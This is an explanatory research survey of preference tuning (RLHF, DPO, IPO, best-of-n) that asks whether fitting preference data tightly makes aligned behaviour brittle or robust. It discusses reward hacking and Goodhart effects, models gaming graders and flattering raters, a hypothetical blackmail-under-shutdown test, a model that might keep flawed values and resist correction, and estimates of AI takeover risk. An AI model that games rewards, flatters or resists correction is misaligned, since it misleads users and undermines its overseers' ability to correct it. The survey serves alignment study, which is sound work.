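# Does fitting preference data tightly make aligned behavior more brittle or more robust?

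## What it means to fit preference data tightly

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training. Developers ask people, or another model, which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and record the choices. Training the language model on these choices, called preference data, makes it more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. Much of a chatbot's tone and helpfulness comes from this stage, and developers also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

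Researchers disagree about what happens when a developer trains a model hard on preference data. Some expect brittle behavior, where the model matches the judgments it was trained on but stops behaving well in situations that look different. Others expect hard training on good conduct to produce a stable trait that holds in situations the training didn't cover. A third group thinks the content of the data matters more than the intensity of the training. Part of the disagreement comes from ambiguous terms. "Fitting tightly" can mean at least four things a developer might do, and "robust" can mean any of three properties, so two experiments can seem to contradict each other when they are measuring unrelated things.

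### From comparisons to scores

A model that has only been pretrained predicts how a text continues, so it may not answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of such a model continuing "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer. The developer collects example answers, called demonstrations, and trains the model to give a higher probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in them.

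After demonstrations, developers use comparisons between answers, because most people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in 2022, using roughly 10,000 demonstrations, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

A comparison records only which of two answers a rater preferred, and both may be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes a rater who sees two answers to a medical question and picks the cautious one over a shorter one that omits a vital caveat. That choice doesn't reveal how much the rater valued caution, how much they minded the extra length, or how they would judge two longer answers.

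To get a training signal out of such records, developers usually fit a reward model. This is typically a copy of the language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number, the score, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry formula links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made.

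The formula depends only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt changes nothing. As Zhao points out, the score therefore contains no information about whether an answer is good in absolute terms, and two dreadful answers can differ by three points. For each comparison, the training loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choice. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of zero, 0.31 at a gap of 1, and 0.05 at a gap of 3. Because it keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, more training keeps widening the gaps long after the ranking is right, unless conflicting verdicts on similar answers counteract this.

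### From scores to behavior

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well. The language model is called the "policy" here because it is a distribution over possible answers. To limit how far training optimizes the score, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, scaled by a setting called β.

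One can work out exactly which policy strikes the best balance between score and penalty:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

Reinforcement learning only approximates this optimum, because nobody can list every possible answer, but the formula still shows how β affects the result. Suppose the starting model produced two answers equally often, and the better one has a reward one point higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, about a quarter of raters would still choose the other. With β at 1, the optimal policy reproduces that split and writes the better answer 73% of the time. With β at 0.1 and the same preference data, the majority's choice becomes nearly certain, and the policy writes the better answer about 22,000 times for each time it writes the other.

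Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. It solves the formula for the score instead of the policy. If a trained policy is optimal for some score, that score must equal β times the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made the answer, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt, so the developer can put the implied score gap straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy on pairs, raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Each update gets weaker as the implied gap grows.

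The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall even as the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer drops further. The lost probability shifts to answers outside the pair. Lambert calls this preference displacement and notes that its practical effect is poorly understood.

Best-of-n is the simplest method and does not train the policy. The developer samples n answers, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling also selects answers by score, but then fine-tunes the model on them. Lambert reports that successful versions of rejection sampling have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

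### Measuring how far the policy has moved

All of these methods move the policy away from where it started, and researchers usually measure how far with the KL divergence. For each answer, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this number over answers drawn from the new policy, measured in nats. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

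Best-of-n makes a good worked case because the arithmetic is short. Rank every answer the model might give by its score, and place the ranks on a scale from 0 to 1 so that an ordinary sample lands anywhere on the scale with equal density. The best of n samples lands near the top, with density n·u^(n−1) at rank u. The average logarithm of that density is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u, and for the best of n samples the average of log u is −1/n. Hence

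KL = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16 this gives 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats, which means the chosen answer is typically about six times as likely as it was under the starting model. The divergence grows slowly from there, reaching about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used samples as large as 60,000, which gives about 10 nats.

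Researchers long treated the formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Best-of-16 then picks the better one almost every time, and the true divergence is 0.69 nats, far below the formula's 1.84. As n grows, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, but the formula increases without limit. The bound is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in n tries. If no single answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for a paragraph of free text but much too high for yes-or-no questions.

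KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not in which direction. A policy can drift a long way in habits that don't affect any reward model's score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across different methods, since four nats of reinforcement learning are not equivalent to four nats of best-of-n.

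### Four meanings of "tight"

Fitting preference data tightly may refer to the reward model, which fits tightly when it gives the higher score to the answer that raters chose in nearly every comparison. This report calls that property reward-model fit. A close fit on comparisons held out from training means the model has learned something general about the raters' preferences, but if the fit is close only on the training comparisons, the model may also have learned the raters' mistakes and quirks. Raters disagree often enough that the data contains many of these. According to Lambert, the usual precaution is to train the reward model for a single pass over the data.

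Optimization pressure is how far the developer pushes the policy toward high scores. A lower β, more steps of reinforcement learning or a larger n all increase it. Pressure can vary independently of reward-model fit, since a developer can push very hard against a poor reward model. The score that training maximizes is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true quality of the answer, the gold reward. Enough pressure can raise the proxy reward while the gold reward falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

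Tight fitting can also come from repetition, which means making more passes over the same examples. Repetition can affect demonstrations, reward models and DPO. People often confuse it with having more data, because both mean more training steps. Gao and colleagues separated the two by comparing reward models trained for four passes over one set of comparisons with reward models trained for one pass over a set four times as large. Because the preference loss never reaches zero, each extra pass widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses even in pairs the model already ranks correctly. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, tries to prevent this by setting a finite target for the gap.

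Finally, the training examples may closely resemble the eventual test. Suppose a developer trains a model on conversations that feature a threatened shutdown and a secret the model could use for blackmail, then tests whether it resorts to blackmail when somebody threatens to shut it down. The model may pass because it has seen similar conversations. This can happen after one gentle pass over the data, with little KL divergence from the original model. Good training data ought to resemble the situations a model will meet, but the resemblance becomes a problem when people treat the test result as evidence about other kinds of situations.

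These four can easily vary independently in practice. Best-of-1,000 sampling applies heavy optimization pressure without any passes over policy training data. Ten passes of DPO with a large β repeat the same data many times but may leave the policy close to its starting point. So a finding that "more training hurts" needs to specify which of the four increased.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Good behavior may need to hold in a new domain, where the model meets topics or styles that its training left out, without anyone trying to make it fail. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tests three such shifts: from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news, from questions about engineering to questions about cooking, and from cybercrime requests to requests involving violence. It reports the gap between a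 model's performance in the old domain and in the new one. A small gap does not necessarily mean good performance, because a model that does equally badly in both domains has a gap of zero.

A hostile user searches for wording that makes the model misbehave, perhaps by presenting a forbidden request as fiction, and keeps trying until something works. An average over ordinary prompts is a poor guide to the worst case such a user can find. Zhao points out that, in general, a guarantee against an attacker depends on assumptions about the attacker, and natural variation in the inputs does not supply them.

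The last meaning concerns further training. In the other two cases only the input changes, but further training also changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Behavior that survives any prompt might still disappear after a short round of fine-tuning on unrelated material. Further training after preference tuning is common. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert describes, follows its preference stage with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Several recent recipes train specialist models separately and then distill them, which means training a single model to match what the specialists produce. Preference-tuned behavior may therefore have to survive the developer's own later stages before any outsider has access to the model.

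Further training can erode good behavior or, worse, cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example leads to broad bad behavior.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

Most discussions of generalization are about how a model handles new prompts. Preference tuning adds a second source of novelty, even when the prompts stay the same.

Raters compare answers from a model, often the policy before tuning, and the reward model learns to score answers like these. As optimization raises the policy's scores, its answers start to differ from the ones raters saw. They may be longer, more confident or formatted differently. The more the developer optimizes the policy, the more the reward model has to extrapolate from its training data to score these answers.

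Zhao illustrates this with length. Suppose raters tend to favor detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications. A reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, which works well enough on the original answers. Optimization can then produce needlessly long answers that score well but serve the reader worse. This is a mild case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

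The KL penalty exists largely to limit this problem, by keeping the policy close to answers that the reward model can judge. Fresh data also helps, so developers often collect new comparisons on answers from the current model or a near relative. Lambert mentions that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Standard DPO, however, trains on a fixed set of pairs while the policy moves away from them.

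Researchers can test how a tuned model handles unfamiliar prompts by trying it in a new domain. They can look for problems with unfamiliar answers using the old prompts, but they have to judge those answers by a standard other than the reward model that shaped them. An experiment that includes only one of these tests gives little evidence about the problem the other is meant to detect.

### Evidence from other kinds of training

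Much of the experimental evidence on brittleness and robustness comes from SFT on demonstrations, and some comes from reinforcement learning on rubrics, rather than from training on pairwise preferences. Both methods are similar enough to preference tuning to be informative, but they differ enough that applying their results to it requires justification.

A demonstration pairs a prompt with one answer to copy, while a preference record holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Some methods use a third format, a single answer marked desirable or undesirable. Imitation, which trains on demonstrations, has no rejected answer, so it never directly pushes the model away from anything. It works token by token on text that somebody else wrote, whereas RLHF scores whole answers that the policy wrote itself. Imitation also uses no reward model, so an experiment on demonstrations cannot show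 a policy exploiting the errors of a learned score. It can still show what repetition does, or what happens when training examples resemble the test.

A rubric is a written checklist for a particular prompt. A judge model checks each answer against the items, and the results add up to a reward. In an example that Lambert reproduces, the prompt asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. One item requires exactly five artifacts, while another asks for language that "stimulates curiosity and critical thinking". Rubric experiments involve optimization pressure, and a policy can exploit flaws in how the checklist was written or in how the judge applies it. A reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons has other weaknesses, such as a bias toward longer answers, which nobody chose and which may be hard to notice. Results from rubric experiments are therefore evidence about optimizing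 against a proxy in general, but weaker evidence about proxies learned from comparisons.

Preference pairs may not record anyone's judgment of which answer is better. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two recent open models, took the chosen answers from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model of the same family. Karouzos and colleagues built some of their training pairs similarly, assuming that a stronger model's answer beats the original answer in the dataset. Fitting such pairs tightly means learning to sound like the larger model, whether or not people would agree with the ranking in each case.

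## The view that stronger optimization makes alignment brittle

Researchers who expect stronger optimization to make behavior brittle usually point to errors in the reward model. The model learns from a limited number of comparisons by fallible raters, so some of its scores are wrong, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the model overrates it. Light optimization mostly leads the policy to good answers, since they are more common. As optimization gets stronger, the policy is pushed toward answers with higher scores, a growing share of which are overrated, and it learns to write them.

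In this argument, "tight fitting" means optimization pressure. Its proponents would welcome a reward model that closely fits sound judgments, because it would leave fewer errors for optimization to exploit. They expect brittleness to come mainly from unfamiliar answers, so good behavior can fail even on familiar prompts.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

The argument applies Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four effects that go by this name. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates them with height as a proxy for basketball skill.

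Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Tall people tend to be better basketball players, but a coach who picks purely on height also picks people who are less skilled than you'd expect from their height. The best player in the league may be 6'3", and a random seven-footer is probably worse than he is.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values so unusual that the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood 8'11" and needed leg braces to walk. In preference tuning, this happens when a reward model that learned to score detailed answers highly is given absurdly long ones.

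In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a person who takes up basketball hoping to grow taller. Gao and colleagues point out that length can fail as a proxy in this way too, when the policy adds words without adding information.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different aims, such as an aspiring basketball player who lies about their height. In preference tuning, that party could be the policy, if it were capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their findings might not extend to models that could.

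The four kinds differ widely in how much harm they do. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theory paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest to correct for, since anyone who knows how noisy a proxy is can discount it using Bayes' rule. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the relationship between proxy and goal changes sharply, often outside the range anyone has observed.

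### Why ordinary noise never causes a decline

Suppose an answer's true quality X follows a normal distribution with an average of zero, and its proxy score is X plus independent normal noise Z, which also averages zero. Now take an answer with a score of s. If its quality is x, the noise must have been s − x, and the relative likelihood of that combination is

e^(−x² / 2Var(X)) × e^(−(s − x)² / 2Var(Z))

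This is largest where x / Var(X) = (s − x) / Var(Z). The product is itself a normal curve in x, so its peak is also its average, and solving for x gives

expected quality = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality has a variance of 1 and noise has a variance of 0.25, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4, and the other 0.6 is expected noise. If a better-fitted reward model cut the noise variance to 0.05, the expected quality would be about 2.86.

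The fraction multiplying s is always positive, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. With the original variances, the best-scoring of 10 answers has an average score of 1.72 and an average quality of 1.38. For the best of 1,000, these averages rise to 3.62 and 2.90. The gap between score and quality has doubled, so a developer who trusts the scores will overestimate quality by more, but the answers have still improved. Garrabrant therefore advises continuing to choose the option with the highest proxy value in this situation.

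Regressional Goodhart of this kind would therefore make gains slower than the scores suggest, but would never cause a loss. Gao and colleagues observed losses, which a later section covers, so they concluded that something else must be involved and mainly suspected extremal Goodhart.

### How a rare error causes one

A small change to the noise is enough to make quality fall. In this hypothetical example, quality is again normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The reward model scores 999 out of 1,000 answers perfectly and gives the remaining one a false bonus of 10 points, regardless of its quality. A developer then uses best-of-n.

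| Answers sampled (n) | Average score of the pick | Average true quality | Quality if there were no false bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

At n = 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no overrated answer, in which case the pick has an average quality of 3.24. There is another 37% chance that it contains exactly one. The developer then picks that answer, and its quality averages zero because the bonus is unrelated to quality. In the remaining 26% of cases, the developer gets the best of two or more overrated answers, with an average quality of about 0.7. The overall average is 1.4, which is worse than the best of 10.

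Quality eventually recovers, because a very large sample contains many overrated answers and best-of-n picks the best of those. But the developer would need more than 50,000 samples to get back to the quality of 2.3 that 100 samples gave. On an ordinary test using random pairs of answers, the reward model would still rank 99.9% of the pairs correctly.

A real example from Gao and colleagues looks similar at first. They asked a model the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a very small reward model to pick the best answer. The best of 10 was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the top answer described a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The gold score came from a larger reward model, which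 evidently had errors of its own. Scores on single questions are erratic, and the trends become clear only when averaged over many questions.

Quality can also fall without any false bonuses, because only some combinations of proxy and goal values are possible. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a proxy and a goal that are positively correlated, but whose joint values must lie inside a large circle. Drawing more samples and keeping the one with the highest proxy value improves both at first. With enough samples, the chosen point lies at the far edge of the circle along the proxy's axis, where the goal is back at zero.

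### Errors with no upper limit

The false bonus above had a fixed size. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied whether the KL penalty in RLHF protects against errors that can be arbitrarily large. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. Power laws, which describe many real-world quantities, are heavy-tailed, unlike normal distributions.

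Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and a policy copies the starting model except that 1% of the time it writes an answer with an error above 1,000. Its average score rises by about 15 points, and its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.15 nats. A policy that writes an answer with an error above 1,000,000 once in every 100,000 answers gains the same 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. As the errors become rarer and larger in this way, the gain stays the same while the KL divergence goes to zero. If the chance of an error above t were e^−t, which is light-tailed, each of these policies would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

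Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for any heavy-tailed error and carries over to models that write text one token at a time. A policy can therefore have almost no KL divergence from its starting point and an enormous score, yet be no better than before. They also studied a simpler form of optimization that accepts any answer scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to where it started. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, so choosing a higher score means choosing something worse.

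These proofs show that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training will find them, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

The formula for the optimal RLHF policy, which includes the factor e^(score / β), shows why. When the score is quality plus error, this factor equals e^(quality / β) × e^(error / β). If errors are unrelated to quality, the error factor favors good and bad answers alike, while the quality factor still favors good ones. With β at 1, the optimal policy in the false-bonus example writes overrated answers 96% of the time, but its average quality still rises from 0 to 1. The decline in the table is partly due to best-of-n, which uses up its samples finding answers with the bonus.

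Whether the errors are independent of quality matters a great deal. If every overrated answer in the example instead has a quality of exactly 0, lowering β from 2 to 1 raises the average score from 1.6 to 9.4 and cuts average quality from 0.44 to 0.07. The errors are no larger or more common than before, but they now occur only on mediocre answers.

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found score distributions that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence, for a gain of about 0.02 points. So heavy tails probably don't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured, and Kwa and colleagues suspect the cause is dependence between error and quality. But the evidence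 comes from two small models and an incomplete search, and they expect that future sources of reward could well have heavier tails.

### When every rater agrees

DPO has a related weakness, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Azar and colleagues described it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) sets out the steps. Suppose raters chose answer A over answer B every time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 100% chance of being chosen only when the gap between the two scores is infinite. In DPO, that gap equals β times the change in the log odds of A against B, so a perfect fit requires a policy that never writes B. Raising β to keep the policy close to its starting point gives no protection, because the required change is infinite for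 every β above zero.

This can matter even when raters disagree, because a dataset with one verdict per pair makes every pair look unanimous. Suppose four in five raters would pick A over B. With β at 1, the optimal policy for their real preferences multiplies the odds of A against B by four, but if the one recorded verdict favors A, the optimal policy for that verdict never produces B.

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO as a fix. It targets a change in log odds of 1/(2β), so with β at 0.1 the odds change by a factor of about 150 and then stop. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), they ran a synthetic experiment with a simple choice among options, in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

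IPO also has a weakness. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that controlling the ratio between two answers' probabilities doesn't control the probabilities themselves, so both can drift from the starting model together. The KL penalty may also be at fault. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a problem with scarce data in which DPO moves too much probability away from a safe baseline action, while a variant with a stronger, chi-squared penalty keeps more probability on that action.

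How much this affects real models depends on how long training lasts. DPO pushes the gap toward infinity, but once the gap reaches 10, the weight on a pair's update has already fallen to about 1 in 22,000. A single pass over the data is likely to leave most gaps modest. This part of the case therefore concerns repeated training on the same data, and it gives little reason to worry about a developer who makes one pass over a large dataset.

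### From bad answers to dangerous agents

Many people who hold this view are more concerned about capable agents than about harmless errors such as an overrated answer to a riddle. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider agents whose reward depends only on outcomes. In their picture, competence makes a wrong objective dangerous. A robot with random, untrained controls would fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot told to maximize a random reward function would do everything in its power to produce whatever outcomes that function rewarded, and might leave the world unrecognizable.

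Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward of this kind does catastrophically badly unless the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designer wants. This includes rewards learned from human comparisons, for which the comparison data would need at least that many bits. They also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results, much as a moderate n did in the table above. The proof assumes that the agent knows its environment, maximizes its reward exactly, and never has its reward updated. Present training falls short of these conditions in several ways, so the theorem is better read as a warning about stronger optimization than as a description of today's chatbots.

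The best-known current proponent is probably Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI, invented RLHF there, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his estimate for the coming year. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his reason, which is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. This is close to the argument of this section.

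In an interview that month with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano did expect that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But he gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. His forecast also depends on how fast capabilities will grow, and it concerns training on graded tasks generally, so it is fairly weak evidence about whether a given amount of preference tuning makes a chatbot brittle.

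Some alignment researchers give another reason why flaws in a model's values might persist even if they start small. A capable model that has learned a bad habit in arithmetic will tend to notice, because its code crashes or its results contradict each other. A tendency to flatter, learned from its raters, causes no such failures. The model may examine that tendency and decide to keep it, since it would be judging by the values it already has. A model could be trained to want correction, but the training would have to instill that wish accurately too. On this account, the problem differs from ordinary overfitting because the training data itself may reward something slightly different from what the developer wanted, and a model that fits the data very well learns that difference too.

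### Where the reward is right

The main reply is that these arguments all concern errors in the reward. Where the reward is correct, the policy has nothing to exploit, and stronger optimization makes it do the right thing more reliably. The regressional formula is consistent with this, since without noise a one-point increase in score means a one-point increase in quality.

This reply seems strong when the model has few options. When a request is plainly dangerous, the model can either comply or refuse, and if the reward model correctly prefers refusal, stronger optimization makes refusal nearly certain. Optimization might still favor a style of refusal that the reward model overrates, perhaps a long and preachy one, but the model would keep refusing. With only two options, optimization is much less likely to find a rare error in the reward model than it is with many possible answers.

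For open-ended answers, the reply is much weaker. The reward model in the false-bonus example was right about 999 answers in 1,000, and optimization still led the policy to the exception. A developer can't count on the policy staying where the reward is accurate, because training pushes it toward the highest scores.

A more careful reply is that a reward model can make mistakes and still be safe to optimize if it is suitably cautious. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show this in a simplified model of preference tuning in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Suppose each answer's score equals its expected true quality, given everything the comparisons reveal. Then for any policy based on those comparisons, average score equals average quality. Some answers are overrated and others underrated, but selecting high-scoring answers doesn't systematically lead to lower quality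 than their scores predict. Such a reward model would give an average score to an answer it had no information about, however impressive the answer looked.

The same paper shows how much that caution limits improvement. In its model, the quality of each answer is independent and normally distributed, so comparisons give no information about answers outside the comparison data, and all the improvement must come from answers within it. Even if every answer suits every prompt, 30,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.7 standard deviations in quality, and ten times as many raise the limit only to 5.2. Real reward models do better by generalizing from one answer to similar ones, but this also leads them to overrate answers nobody has checked. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't make a reward model cautious about unfamiliar answers, although researchers have tried to add this caution.

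A reward model can also predict raters' choices perfectly and still reward behavior that people don't actually want. If most raters enjoy flattery, the model will reward flattery, and testing it on further choices by the same raters will reveal no error. Fitting the reward model more closely wouldn't help, and optimizing harder against it would produce more consistent flattery. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this mismatch between what raters choose and what people want.

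Even so, the reply points to a gap in the brittleness argument, which doesn't establish how a policy generalizes from correct rewards. A policy might be correctly rewarded for thousands of honest answers, but the mathematics of proxies doesn't determine whether it learns to be honest in general or only in conversations like the ones it was trained on.

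## The view that reinforcing good traits makes alignment robust

Some researchers expect that a model rewarded for thousands of honest answers will usually become honest in general. In their account, pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many kinds of people, and later training picks out one of them. Rewarding honest answers about medicine would then make the model imitate an honest person, who would also be honest about code.

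As in the argument for brittleness, "tight fitting" here means optimization pressure, but toward good conduct. The main kind of robustness these researchers expect is good behavior in new domains.

### Choosing among characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the argument in full in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they credit earlier writers with the basic idea. A model that predicts text has to predict what the people in the text will do. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. From a huge body of text, it learns to imitate real people, fictional characters and AI systems, which Marks and colleagues call personas.

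A developer then formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and trains the model on the Assistant's lines. According to Marks and colleagues, this training mostly refines the model's representation of the Assistant's character. They predict that each training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give that answer to that prompt. This would explain, for example, why training a model to use archaic names for birds can lead it to state that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

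A strict version of the idea treats training as Bayesian updating, with each example as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose a user asks a model to confirm a citation that it can't verify. An honest character would admit this 90% of the time, and a flatterer 45%. Each training example that contains the admission then doubles the odds that the character is honest rather than a flatterer. If the odds start at 1 to 100, fourteen examples raise them to about 164 to 1. The Assistant would also pick up the honest character's other habits, such as not cheating on a coding test, even though no example involved code.

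A third character might be just as honest about citations but cheat at coding. It would also admit the problem 90% of the time, so the examples never change its odds against the honest character. Repeating them a thousand times wouldn't help, and neither would lowering β, the setting that limits how far the policy moves, because both characters give the answer that the reward favors. Whether honesty spreads to code depends on which of the two was more plausible after pretraining, unless the developer adds examples on which they would behave differently. The persona argument is therefore a reason to expect good traits to spread, but it supports varying the training data more than optimizing harder on the same data.

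Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this view, in which post-training changes only the model's picture of the Assistant, goes too far. In one experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a user's message that left the next task to a coin flip. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In tests of this kind, its pretrained base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's character shouldn't affect a coin that the user flips, so post-training had changed more than the model's picture of the Assistant.

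The claim that personas come from pretraining has more direct support. Researchers can find directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and adding one makes the model show more of that trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted these directions early in the pretraining of OLMo 3, and the same directions still worked on the finished model after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. These later stages mostly strengthened or weakened the traits, and DPO was mainly where they weakened.

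Later training still seems necessary to bring a persona out. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes how to instill good values in a persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, a model trained this way scored 52.1% on a multiple-choice test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training.

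### Good behavior without a good character

A model can also produce the rewarded answers without having the character they suggest. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can imitate two people, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to imitate a dishonest Alice, or it might switch to an honest Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and its answers would be the same either way. In the same way, a model's good behavior could be very brittle because it imitates a careful person only in conversations that resemble its training and someone else the rest of the time.

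Marks and colleagues expect models to rely heavily on personas, because adapting something a network already has is easier than building it from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior with no persona behind it. Networks that started from random weights, with no human games to learn from, reached superhuman play at chess and Go. Marks and colleagues expect that training on a much larger scale would give language models more opportunity to develop goals that don't come from a persona. They didn't notice their theory getting worse at predicting behavior during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could become much less useful in future.

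The persona argument gives only limited support for strong optimization, because it is most secure when later training changes the pretrained model only a little. Its proponents are least sure that it holds under the strongest optimization.

### Whether alignment is one trait or many

If training shifts a whole character, models that do well on one test of alignment should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, checked this at OpenAI by running 13 of the company's models through 33 tests of deception, reward hacking, flattery, factual accuracy and similar behavior. They then compared the models' rankings on each pair of tests. The average rank correlation was 0.107, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

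To see what chance would produce, they shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times. In 95% of the shuffles, the average correlation fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the observed average is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is still very small. At a correlation of 0.107, the ranking on one test accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the ranking on the other.

They also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variance between models. This combination captured 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in the shuffled data. It also had some power to predict results on a test left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.288 between its ranking of the models and their ranking on the missing test.

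Part of the correlation between tests reflects general ability, since a model that knows more will make fewer factual errors. After Jagadeesh and colleagues removed the part of each score that science, mathematics and coding results could predict, the average correlation fell to 0.063, but the main component's share hardly changed, at 28.8%. Models' scores weren't strongly correlated even between EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, which both measure reward hacking.

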